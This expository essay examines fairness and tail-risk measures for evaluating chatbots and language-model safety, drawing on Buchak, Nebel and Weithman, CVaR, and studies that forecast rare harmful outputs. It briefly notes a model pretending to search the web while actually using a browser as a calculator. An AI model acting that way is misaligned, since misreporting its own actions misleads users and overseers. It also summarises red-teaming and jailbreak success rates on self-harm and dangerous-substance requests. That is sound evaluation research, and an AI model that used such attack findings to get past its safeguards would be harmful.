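Buchak compares the rules using two hypothetical policies. Under Policy X, 20% of people have a utility of 1, 50% have 4, 29% have 6 and 1% have 7. Policy Y gives everyone 4.

The average for X is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.29 × 6 + 0.01 × 7 = 4.01, so Harsanyi's rule narrowly favours X. Maximin gives X a value of 1 and favours Y.

Buchak's rule adds up benefits from the bottom. Everyone under X gets at least 1, 80% get at least 3 more, 30% get a further 2, and 1% get a further 1. A risk function *r*(*p*) determines how much a benefit counts if only the best-off share *p* of people receives it. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the value is

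$$1 + 0.8^2\times 3 + 0.3^2\times 2 + 0.01^2\times 1 = 3.1001 ,$$

so Y is better. The same calculation can be set out as weights on people:

| Position under Policy X | Utility | Average | *r*(*p*) = *p*² | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Next 50% | 4 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Next 29% | 6 | 0.29 | 0.0899 | 0 |
| Best-off 1% | 7 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Value of the policy | | 4.01 | 3.1001 | 1 |

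The choice between X and Y is so close that it tests only whether the worse-off should get any extra weight. Even replacing *p* with *p* to the power 1.01 makes Y better. The value of 3.1001 is more informative because someone with this attitude would be indifferent between X and a policy that gave everyone 3.1001. They would therefore accept almost a quarter less average utility in exchange for equality.

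### From the risk function to the spectrum

A risk function and a spectrum describe the same weights. Arrange people from best-off to worst-off, and let *u* be a position in that order, from 0 to 1. Buchak's rule gives the best-off share *p* a combined weight of *r*(*p*). A spectral measure gives those same people the area under φ from 0 to *p*. The rules therefore agree when

$$r(p)=\int_0^p \varphi(u)\,du, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varphi(u)=\frac{dr}{du}.$$

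For *r*(*p*) = *p*², this gives φ(u) = 2u, the spectrum that ranked the three chatbots A, B, C. With five equal groups, the weights are the same as before, from 1/25 for the best-off group to 9/25 for the worst-off. The match holds for Policy X. With loss defined as 7 minus utility, its losses are 6, 3, 1 and 0, and their spectral risk is 3.8999, which is 7 minus 3.1001.

Chatbot A's spectral score is 5.6%. A person with the risk function *p*² would therefore prefer any chatbot that failed everyone equally at a rate below 5.6%, even though A's average failure rate is only 4%.

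CVaR also has a risk function, which is zero for every *p* up to 1 − α and then rises in a straight line to 1. Maximin is the limit in which *r* stays at zero until *p* reaches 1.

### What Rawls's principle applies to

When maximin is applied to groups instead of people, it becomes the worst-group loss. Rawls's version of maximin, the "difference principle", applies only to the basic structure of society, meaning the main institutions that distribute goods such as income, wealth and opportunity, and only once everyone has equal basic liberties. Harsanyi quotes Rawls's remark that maximin is "not meant to apply to small-scale situations", such as how a doctor should treat patients. A health service's choice of chatbot is much more like the doctor's decision than the design of society's main institutions.

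Harsanyi calls this defence "singularly inept" because any small case can be scaled up to hundreds of thousands of people, and he asks what number could mark the boundary between small and large. This reply misses part of Rawls's point, which is that the right principle for a thing depends on what kind of thing it is. A society's basic institutions differ from a hospital's drug policy in more than size. Even so, anyone who applies maximin to a drug policy or a chatbot needs an argument that Rawls did not supply.

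Harsanyi's counterexamples give reason to doubt that such an argument exists. In one, society can spend a surplus either on advanced mathematics for a gifted student or on training for a severely disabled person, who would gain only something minor, such as learning to tie shoelaces. Maximin requires the training, however small its benefit and however large the student's loss. A less convincing example involves a doctor who has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. Harsanyi thinks maximin favours the cancer patient, who is already worse off. But if the doctor compares how long each patient will live, maximin is tied, because someone dies of pneumonia either way. The lexical version of the rule, which breaks ties by looking at the next-worst-off person, would then favour the healthier patient.

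Rawls also had grounds for the difference principle other than extreme caution. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, calls maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices "two very different things", and sets out to defend the first without the second. Rawls states a deeper commitment at the start of *A Theory of Justice*, that justice does not let larger advantages for many outweigh sacrifices imposed on a few. Later he appealed to reciprocity, the idea that everyone should gain relative to a fair starting point. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that this starting point is an equal division of income and wealth, because existing holdings may reflect past injustice. If B's uniform failure rate of 6% were the starting point for the chatbots, moving to A would fail this test regardless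 of anyone's attitude to risk, because group 5's rate would double.

### How cautious to be on behalf of a stranger

Buchak defends the fourth premise with a medical example. An acquaintance has a sore shoulder, and the cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm, leaving moderate pain, and would help a pulled muscle a little. People may reasonably choose either treatment for themselves, but they should choose ice for someone whose attitude to risk they don't know, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. Maximin, by contrast, would require ice however small the chance of a pulled muscle.

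Behind the veil, everyone chooses for people whose attitudes they don't know, so the same caution applies. Buchak connects this caution with what society can justify to each citizen. Anyone who would have done better under another policy has a complaint, and a worse-off person's complaint needs a stronger answer. Rawls argued that better-off people can accept a sacrifice more easily because they are more fortunate. Buchak agrees, but only within limits. The better-off can readily accept losing 10 units of utility so that the worse-off gain 20, but perhaps not losing 2,000 so that the worse-off gain 10.

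This reasoning supports something between the average and maximin but doesn't identify a particular spectrum. Buchak uses *p*² as an illustration and doesn't argue that it is the most cautious reasonable attitude. There may not be a single most cautious one. Suppose one reasonable person uses *p*² and another uses CVaR at α = 0.6. CVaR gives less weight to the best-off share *p* when *p* is below two thirds, and *p*² gives less when it is above. Buchak's formula takes the lower value at each *p*. The resulting spectrum drops from 1.67 to 1.33 as *p* rises past two thirds, so some people would count for less than people slightly better off. Buchak tentatively assumes this doesn't happen.

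A spectrum also doesn't set a single ratio between the weights of the worst-off and best-off groups, because the ratio depends on the number of groups. Under φ(u) = 2u, the worst-off group has 3 times the weight of the best-off if there are two groups of equal size, 5 times if there are three, and 9 times if there are five. Buchak cites a 1993 study by Erik Nord in which people judging health policies gave the worst-off about five times as much weight as the best-off. Most of them were much less cautious about risks to themselves. Buchak's view can explain that difference, because it says we should be cautious by default when choosing for strangers, while individuals may take more risk for themselves. But the factor of five comes from particular health scenarios, so it can't determine the spectrum for other decisions.

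### Relative or absolute priority

In *Relative Priority*, Buchak defends rank-weighting without the veil of ignorance, arguing that the good of a society depends more on its worse-off members. If three people have utilities of 100, 200 and 300, *p*² again gives weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, so the value is about 156, compared with 200 if everyone had 200. On this account, inequality lowers the value only because the worse-off have more weight, not because it is bad in itself.

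The main rival is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the lower a person's welfare is in absolute terms, whatever other people have. Power means treat losses similarly, since the weight on each group's loss depends on the size of that loss. Prioritarians can therefore accept the independence axiom, under which unaffected groups don't influence the ranking, whereas rank-weighting violates it.

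Buchak objects that prioritarianism goes wrong when only one person is involved. Suppose Ann can have 200 units of utility for certain or toss a coin for 100 or 300, with a tiny bonus if she tosses. If she maximises expected utility, she should toss. A prioritarian who values 100, 200 and 300 units at 100, 190 and 250 would choose the certain 200 for her, because it is worth 190 and the coin toss only about 175. Rank-weighting doesn't create this conflict, because a lone person has all the weight. Prioritarians can avoid the objection by evaluating each person's expected utility instead of final outcomes.

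### When the outcome is uncertain

Nebel's *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* shows that rank-weighting has problems when a policy's results are uncertain, as they usually are. The examples have two people, Cat and Dan, and two equally likely states of the world. Each person gives a weight of 0.75 to their worse outcome and 0.25 to their better one, and society gives the same weights to the worse-off and better-off person. These are the *p*² weights for two positions.

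| Prospect | State 1: Cat, Dan | State 2: Cat, Dan | Value in state 1 | Value in state 2 | Value to Cat | Value to Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 20, 20 | 50, 10 | 20 | 20 | 27.5 | 12.5 |
| D | 20, 15 | 60, 20 | 16.25 | 30 | 30 | 16.25 |
| E | 10, 20 | 50, 20 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 20 | 20 |
| F | 46, 10 | 10, 46 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |

Ex post evaluation first values the distribution in each state and then combines those values across states. C is worth 20 in both states, so its overall value is 20. D's value is 0.75 × 16.25 + 0.25 × 30, or about 19.7. Society therefore chooses C, although Cat and Dan both prefer D.

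Ex ante evaluation first works out what each prospect is worth to each person, then combines those values across people. E is worth 20 to both people, so its overall value is 20. D's overall value is 0.75 × 16.25 + 0.25 × 30, again about 19.7. E therefore ranks higher, although D produces a better distribution in both states. Nebel adds that an ex ante planner who could learn the true state for free would have to avoid learning it, because the planner would then choose D.

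Nebel argues that the veil leads to neither procedure. A person behind it doesn't know who they are or which state is actual, so they face four equally likely possibilities, being Cat or Dan in state 1 or state 2. The weights on these possibilities, from best to worst, are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16. D scores 20.3, F scores 19, and C and E score 17.5. (Nebel's text ranks C above D, but the calculation gives the reverse.) Ranking D first looks sensible, but the veiled procedure also makes both kinds of mistake. It ranks F above C, although C gives a better distribution in both states, and above E, although both people prefer E to F.

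These results don't depend on the particular weights. Nebel proves that any view that violates independence must sometimes either override a unanimous preference or break the rule that an option with a better result in every state is better. CVaR and the worst-group loss violate independence, so the proof applies to them too. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself can accept that equality sometimes justifies overriding a unanimous preference. That answer is awkward for Buchak, who wants to justify each policy to each person. *Relative Priority* sets uncertain prospects aside as less fundamental, which leaves the conflict unresolved. Nebel rightly concludes only that the examples cast doubt on the argument from the veil, not that they refute rank-weighting.

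The order of evaluation can also affect which of two chatbots scores better. Suppose the first has an undiagnosed fault that will cause a 12% failure rate for group 1 and none for group 2, or the reverse, with equal probability. Each group's expected failure rate is 6%, so the ex ante worst-group loss is 6%. But one group is certain to end up with a 12% failure rate, so the ex post worst-group loss is 12%. If the second chatbot fails both groups 7% of the time, it scores worse than the first on the ex ante measure but better on the ex post measure.

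### Do people behind the veil know their chances?

Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, challenges the second premise, that each person has an equal chance of being anyone. To use this premise, people behind the veil must know how many would be rich, poor or in between under each principle they consider. Those numbers depend on how the principle affects wages, taxes and people's choices of work, and Weithman doubts that anyone could predict them.

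Buchak anticipated this kind of objection in a 2023 article and argued that knowing the class sizes would not bias people. Someone who knows that 60% of people will be in the upper class still doesn't know which class they belong to, so the veil doesn't need to hide that figure. Weithman answers that impartiality isn't enough for a society's most basic principles. If people chose a principle because of the class sizes their society happens to produce, they couldn't then use it to criticise whatever produced those sizes.

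Weithman confines the objection to society's basic structure and leaves open whether Buchak's approach suits narrower questions, such as how to distribute scarce medical resources. The objection has less force for the chatbots, since a health service can count the speakers of each language and its choice won't change the count. The worry about criticism applies again if the service weights groups by how much they use the chatbot, because a badly served group may use it less, and the measure would then treat that lower use as given even though the bad service caused it.

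In *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Stefánsson (2019) keeps some probabilities but makes them uncertain. Suppose one coin is known to be fair and another has either two heads or two tails, with no clue which. Heads seems equally likely on each, yet many people would pay more to bet on the fair coin. This preference for known chances over unknown ones is called ambiguity aversion. Stefánsson argues that it is a form of risk aversion, because people who have it dislike a wider spread of possible chances. If ambiguity aversion is reasonable, Buchak's fourth premise requires people behind the veil to have it.

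The result is a kind of egalitarianism in which the value of a person's welfare depends on the whole distribution. In Stefánsson's example, when nothing is known about other people, belonging to the better-off group has a utility of 9 and belonging to the worse-off group has a utility of 4. In a society split equally between the groups, those values become 3 and 2, so the society's value is 2.5, where a utilitarian would get 6.5. A prioritarian could also get 3 and 2, by taking the square roots of 9 and 4, but would keep the 3 even if everyone were in the better-off group, whereas on Stefánsson's view it would then be higher. Rank-weighting changes people's weights rather than their utilities.

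A defender of the equal-chance premise can reply that if fairness requires people behind the veil to treat their chances as exactly equal, they face no ambiguity to dislike. Whether ambiguity aversion is rational is also disputed. Stefánsson's formula allows so many kinds of dependence on the distribution that it doesn't determine which spectrum to use. Stefánsson acknowledges a more sceptical reading, on which the veil argument is too sensitive to modelling choices to settle the debate.

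### The people outside the tail

CVaR weights people by rank and belongs to the broad mathematical family that Buchak discusses. But it conflicts with the claim that everyone's welfare counts for something, because its risk function is zero for the best-off share 1 − α. Buchak says a risk function must never fall and "perhaps" must always rise, and CVaR's risk function meets only the first condition.

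A change can improve CVaR while causing far more failures than it prevents. Chatbot C fails 1, 1, 3, 9 and 9% of the time for five equal groups, so its CVaR at α = 0.4 is 9%. Suppose a change would make it fail 8.9% of the time for every group, which would improve CVaR to 8.9%. With 10,000 patients in each group, the change would prevent 20 failures in groups 4 and 5 and cause 2,170 in the other three. It is hard to see how a health service could justify this to a patient in group 1, whose risk would rise almost ninefold. The average would rise from 4.6% to 8.9% and the spectral score with φ(u) = 2u from 6.52% to 8.9%, so the change is worse by both measures.

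CVaR gives no weight to people outside the tail, but they aren't necessarily doing well enough to be left out, because α is a share of the population and not a level of welfare. If two of five equally sized groups had failure rates of 51% and the other three had 50%, CVaR at α = 0.4 would give no weight to the three, although they would be badly served too. Buchak mentions a view on which only those in the lowest occupied band of welfare count, for example those who can't meet their basic needs. The edge of such a band is a level of welfare, so this view doesn't justify a cutoff at a fixed share of the population.

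As with levelling down, mixing CVaR with a small weight on the average avoids the problem. A weight above about 2.3% is enough to reject the change to C. A larger weight would protect people outside the tail from less extreme trade-offs, so the ethical question is how large it should be.

### From persons to groups

Part of the veil argument applies directly here. A patient who doesn't know which language they speak is more likely to belong to a large group than a small one. The equal-chance premise therefore supports weighting groups by size before applying the spectrum, not counting every group equally. The demand for justification also applies, since a patient can ask why the service rejected a chatbot that would have served them better.

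The idea of being worse off is harder to apply to risk profiles. Buchak ranks people by how well off they are relative to the rest of society, whereas a risk profile ranks groups by how often one system fails them. A wealthy group could have the highest failure rate. Giving that group the most weight requires an argument that fairness should be judged within this service alone, or that bad medical advice is serious enough to outweigh the group's other advantages.

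Groups can have claims of their own. Rawls wrote in 1958 that the "persons" in a theory of justice may be nations, firms, churches or teams, but gave human individuals "a certain logical priority". Rank-weighting also treats individuals as basic. In Buchak's formula, everyone in a group has the same outcome, which is rarely true of people who share a language or a hospital.

Suppose two groups are the same size. In group 1, half the people have a utility of 0 and half have 10, and in group 2 everyone has 4. The group averages are 5 and 4. If we apply *r*(*p*) = *p*² to the averages, a benefit to someone in group 2 counts three times as much as the same benefit to anyone in group 1. If we apply it to individuals instead, a benefit to someone at 0 counts 1.75 times as much as the same benefit to someone in group 2. The worst-off people are in the group with the better average, so a measure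 of group averages gives them the least weight.

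## When do rare, severe failures call for a tail measure?

Fairness is one reason to give bad outcomes extra weight, but safety researchers usually cite scale. People send language models billions of queries a day, so a failure too rare to appear in a test of a few thousand queries can still occur daily after release. Abhishek and colleagues, whose *SHARP* framework scores models for social harm, conclude that averages hide rare but severe failures and that evaluators should look at the tail.

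### One rare context in ten million queries

Suppose 99.9% of a chatbot's queries each have a 1-in-10-million chance of failing. The other 0.1%, perhaps questions about combining two particular drugs, each have a 1-in-1,000 chance. Over 10 million queries, we would expect about one failure from the ordinary queries (9,990,000 × 0.0000001) and ten from the drug questions (10,000 × 0.001), for a total of about 11.

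A second chatbot fails twice per million queries in every context. The first four rows below give failures per million.

| Measure | Weak on drug questions | Equally reliable everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.1 | 2 |
| CVaR over single outputs, α = 0.05 | 22 | 40 |
| CVaR over contexts, α = 0.05 | 20.1 | 2 |
| Worst context | 1,000 | 2 |
| Expected failures in 10 million queries | 11 | 20 |

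CVaR over contexts (at any α below about 0.53) and the worst context both rank the second chatbot as better, although it causes almost twice as many failures. Fairness could justify that ranking if one group of patients asked all the drug questions, because they would face a 1-in-1,000 risk per question with the first chatbot. If every patient asks such a question now and then, everyone faces the same overall risk, and the second chatbot nearly doubles it.

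When losses are pass-or-fail, CVaR over single outputs agrees with the average, as it did for the three chatbots earlier. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) proves the general result. Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, shows that with pass-or-fail losses, a model with the lowest possible error rate also minimises CVaR, the entropic measure, every quantile and a large family of robust objectives. If every available model fails more than 5% of the time, CVaR at α = 0.05 is 100% for all of them, so it hides differences in failure rate that the average would show.

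### Do averages hide catastrophes?

The average in this example reflects the drug questions, which cause ten of the 11 failures. Fixing them would cut the average by 91%. But a small random test can miss these failures. A sample of 10,000 queries would include about ten drug questions and have only a 1.1% chance of producing any failure, so CVaR computed from that sample would almost certainly miss the problem too. Testing drug questions separately and then weighting the result by how often people ask them would solve this.

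An average already gives catastrophes their full weight if the loss records their true severity. Suppose chatbot P gives slightly bad advice, with a loss of 1, in 1% of conversations, while chatbot Q causes a disaster, with a loss of 1 million, in one conversation in 10 million. P's average loss is 0.01 and Q's is 0.1, so Q's is ten times higher even though Q fails 100,000 times less often.

Using a 5% tail would not change this comparison. CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0.2 for P and 2 for Q, the same ratio as before. If a system has a positive loss in less than a share α of cases, its CVaR over single cases is its average loss divided by α, however severe the losses are. CVaR gives disasters extra weight only if α is smaller than the frequency of ordinary failures. At α = 0.001, CVaR is 1 for P and 100 for Q.

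Anyone who prefers that last comparison needs to explain why a disaster that is a million times as bad as a piece of poor advice should count more than a million times as much.

### Irreversible harm

An average can account for permanent disasters without a tail measure, as long as the loss includes the harm in later years. If a technology has a 1% chance each year of causing a permanent collapse, the chance of collapse within 50 years is about 40%. A loss that records only the harm in the year of the collapse leaves out everything people would have had afterwards.

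Developers also can't learn how often an irreversible disaster happens by waiting for a few, so their estimates will be uncertain. Averaging the estimates partly accounts for this uncertainty. If 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1 million are equally credible, their mean is about 1 in 2,000, which is much closer to the pessimistic estimate.

Someone may still believe that no number of small conveniences can outweigh a death. CVaR doesn't reflect that view, because it trades small losses against large ones even inside the tail. Reflecting it requires a limit on the risk of death, whatever the benefits.

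### Failures that happen together

Eleven expected failures could come from independent accidents or from one shared flaw. Suppose a released model has a 1-in-100 chance of containing a flaw that would cause 1,100 failures. The expected number is still 11, and each query can have the same chance of failing as it would if the failures were independent. Any measure over queries would then have the same value in both cases.

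An evaluator can distinguish independent failures from those caused by the shared flaw by treating the whole deployment as one case and the total number of failures as its loss. At α = 0.01, CVaR is then about 21 failures in the independent case and 1,100 in the shared-flaw case.

Shared flaws are a realistic worry because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, and people can pass around a prompt that defeats its safeguards. Different models may also fail on the same prompts. Abhishek and colleagues found that prompts in one model's worst 5% tend to recur in other models' worst 5%. The effect is modest. Their estimate implies that a prompt one standard deviation worse than usual has about 1.65 times the usual odds of being in a model's worst 5%.

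Whether clustering makes the outcome worse depends on how harm adds up. If 1,100 failures are 100 times as bad as 11, the two situations have the same expected harm, but if a wave of badly advised patients would overwhelm a hospital, the shared flaw is worse. An average of total harm would reflect this difference, but calculating it requires a loss function for the whole deployment, which evaluators rarely have. CVaR over possible deployments is a reasonable substitute, and this is a better argument for a tail measure than irreversibility is. The argument doesn't support CVaR over prompts, which *SHARP* reports.

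### Severity scores that can't be trusted

Evaluators often score severity on a short scale, such as 1 to 10. If an insulting stereotype and instructions for a massacre both get a 10, the average understates the severity of the instructions. CVaR gives the top scores extra weight, but this doesn't correct the problem because both answers get the same extra weight. Its largest multiplier at α = 0.05 is 20, which is far too small if the true severities differ by a factor of a million. A better severity scale would address the error directly.

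CVaR, like the average, requires a scale on which equal steps add equal harm. If the scores only rank outputs by severity, an evaluator can still report how many outputs reach each level.

Abhishek and colleagues illustrate how much depends on the scale. Three AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, judged every answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. A fixed formula turned the judgements into four harm scores between 0 and 1, which the researchers combined as

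$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{4}\log(1-h_i),$$

apart from a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. If only one score is above zero, L is 2.3 when that score is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.99. The last small step adds as much as the entire rise from 0 to 0.9, so even the mean of L gives severe scores a great deal of weight.

The tail figure for each model is the CVaR of L over the worst 5% of the 901 prompts, or about 45 prompts. These are six of the 11 models, with the last column showing the tail before the logarithm stretches it:

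| Model | Mean of L | CVaR of L | CVaR of combined harm, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 | 0.772 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 | 0.962 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 | 0.965 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.29 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.73 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 | 0.998 |

The paper's figures contradict its main claim, that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. In every pair with a twofold difference in CVaR, the means differ at least 2.8-fold. Across all 11 models, the mean varies almost 14-fold and CVaR only fivefold. gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat rank seventh and eighth on both measures, although the paper presents them as a case where the tail reverses a decision.

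Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro served as judges and were also among the models tested, and no human ratings were used to calibrate the results. Removing any one judge changed the ranking little, but that check can't detect a bias that all three share. A refusal can also earn a low harm score without helping the user. The prompts are mostly English and Western, and the researchers chose them because they were sensitive, so the worst 5% of prompts don't represent the worst 5% of real conversations. A test of 901 prompts also provides little evidence about failures that occur once in a million queries.

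### A limit that must not be exceeded

Some duties set a limit on risk. For example, a regulator might decide that no patient may face a risk above 1 in 10,000 per question, whatever other patients gain. If one group asks all the drug questions, the first chatbot breaks this limit and the second meets it, even though the second causes more failures. Such a limit caps the worst-group loss, so it gives a reason to look beyond the average.

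A developer might instead promise to keep the chance of any catastrophe during a deployment below 1%. If failures are independent and each is unlikely, the chance of at least one in *n* queries is approximately

$$1 - e^{-n\mu},$$

where μ is the average probability of failure per query. Only the average matters here. For 10 million queries, the promise requires an average of about 1 in a billion or less, whether the risk is spread evenly or concentrated in one context. Both chatbots exceed that by a factor of more than 1,000.

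With the shared flaw, failures are correlated, so the chance of any failure is only 1%, but the disaster would be much larger. A limit on probability alone would therefore favour the shared flaw over independent failures. A limit on CVaR over deployments would also account for the size of the disaster.

Abhishek and colleagues propose excluding any model whose CVaR exceeds a chosen tolerance. In their data, five models pass at a tolerance of 4, and the same five pass if the mean is limited to 0.6. Some limit on the mean selects the same models as any CVaR limit, except one between 3.50 and 3.78, where Gemini 1.5 Pro passes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fails. A duty to respect a limit can justify a tail measure in principle, but for these models, using one would rarely change which pass.

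### Forecasting failures before they happen

Any of these limits requires an estimate of how often failures will occur. For fairly common failures, developers can estimate the average directly. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. Their predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. Their worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. They predicted that it would use a browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases, but it did so in 35.2. They acknowledge that a simulation of 1 million conversations probably won't include a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million.

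Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by using its elicitation probability, the chance that it leads to the behaviour in question. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that produces a safe answer once may produce a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. Even when no answer in a test is harmful, some queries have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and these higher probabilities indicate what may happen in a larger deployment.

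Let Q(n) be the value such that only one query in *n* has an elicitation probability of Q(n) or higher. It is the value-at-risk of the elicitation probabilities at α = 1/n and serves as a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries. Q(n) grows with *n* because a larger deployment is more likely to include an unusually dangerous query.

To extrapolate, the researchers convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). They then rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a high score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line, with slope *a* and intercept *b*, to the ten highest scores in the test. The forecast score for the worst of *n* queries is

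$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

(The paper's version has the wrong sign in front of *b*.) Since *a* is negative, the score rises with *n*.

Suppose, for example, that Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and the formula implies that it shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. At 10,000 queries it is 2.67, which gives a probability of about 1 in 460. At 100,000 queries it is 1.78, or about 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 queries can therefore warn of much higher probabilities at larger scale, even when its worst query looks nearly harmless.

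Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The extreme-value method underestimated the probability 34% of the time and the simpler method 72%, which matters because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

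In most of these tests, the target was one fixed harmful sentence, so other ways of giving the same instructions did not count. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. Their predictions of whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time. All the forecasts assume that queries after release resemble those in the test, which may not hold if attackers adapt.

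Wording alone can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times without trying to trick the target models. For one request about humiliating someone because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Even so, estimates from 30% of the rewordings predicted the worst risk among the other 70% well.

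The worst query's risk also leaves out the combined risk of many queries that are each unlikely to cause harm. A million queries, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, would produce about ten such answers. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer separately. With 1,000 test queries, that forecast's average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20.

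Every such figure depends on which queries people are assumed to send. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that red teaming, the deliberate search for prompts that make a model fail, doesn't show how likely those failures are. They generate prompts from a fixed artificial distribution and estimate the probability of extremely long or repetitive output, with as few as 200 evaluations. Their estimates for 12 models varied substantially with the prompt distribution, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in real use.

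### Reporting the worst few tasks

A simpler practice is to report the worst few results beside the average. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models*, did this for Rt-LRM, a benchmark with 30 tasks on truthfulness, safety and efficiency. They compared reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with the ordinary models they came from. For each model, they averaged the worst one, three or five task scores. With ten equally weighted safety tasks, these are CVaRs at α = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Negative numbers mean that the reasoning models did worse:

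| Summary | Truthfulness | Safety | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tasks | −3.8 | −2.9 | −4.5 |
| Worst five tasks | −6.0 | −6.5 | −10.1 |
| Worst three tasks | −7.1 | −8.2 | −12.4 |
| Worst task | −9.6 | −11.3 | −18.7 |
| Three tasks that experts chose in advance | −5.7 | −6.1 | −9.5 |

The direction is the same in every row, but a drop of 2.9 points might seem tolerable where a drop of 11.3 would not. The larger figure is the gap between the two models' worst scores, which may come from different tasks. Even so, the decline on the reasoning model's worst task is at least that large, because the original model did at least as well on that task as on its own worst task.

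A worst-task score doesn't show which task produced it. Attacks on two reasoning models, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero and DeepMath-Zero, succeeded 74% and 72% of the time overall. The rates were 97% and 53% on self-harm, and 66% and 94% on copyright. Their averages and worst scores are similar, but a mental health service would have good reason to prefer DeepMath-Zero. Using the tasks that experts chose before seeing any results avoids part of this difficulty, because those tasks are the same for every model.

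### When the worst case is too strict

A worst-case measure that counts any failure a model could produce can't guide a choice between models, because with enough attempts most models would fail on most requests and score nearly the same. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small models that their developers had trained to be safe. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 answers per request, 74% had produced at least one, and for Llama-3.2-1B the figure was 99.5%.

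A comparison between models is more informative when it states the number of attempts. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie at 1.6% with one answer each, but after 10,000 answers Qwen2.5-7B has the lower figure, at 64%.

The worst case also does not account for how often a context occurs. If the first chatbot's drug questions made up one query in a billion instead of one in 1,000, they would cause about one failure per trillion queries, but the worst-context score would still be 1 in 1,000. A developer who made ordinary answers less reliable to improve that score would harm many more people than they helped. Jones and colleagues similarly warn that a deliberate search can find failures too rare to ever occur in practice. Their forecasts avoid this by considering only the worst of the *n* queries that a deployment will receive.

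That restriction is reasonable when users are not trying to cause a failure. An attacker who discovers the weakness on drug questions and asks 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of causing at least one failure, however rarely other people ask them. Against such an attacker, the failure rate in the worst context matters more than the average. If the weakness merely becomes better known and drug questions grow from 0.1% to 1% of queries, the expected number of failures in 10 million queries rises from 11 to 101. CVaR over contexts at α = 0.1 gives the same figure, because it lets any context become at most ten times as common.

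## Does training on a stricter measure produce a better system?

A developer can use a risk measure to train a system as well as to evaluate it. Training to minimise the worst-group loss has greatly improved performance for small groups on some image and text datasets where ordinarily trained models learn a misleading shortcut. It has rarely helped with hospital and census records, and results for language models vary with the model and the task. The benefit depends largely on whether the groups' interests really conflict or the training procedure has merely failed to find a better model.

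### How group DRO works

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the highest average loss over a set of possible data distributions. In group DRO, the set contains every possible mix of the groups, so the objective is the worst-group loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced an algorithm that makes this practical for large neural networks. In outline, it starts with equal weights and repeats three steps:

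1. Measure each group's current loss on a sample of training cases.
2. Raise the weights of groups with high losses exponentially, then rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model to lower the weighted average of the group losses.

The second step is

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}},$$

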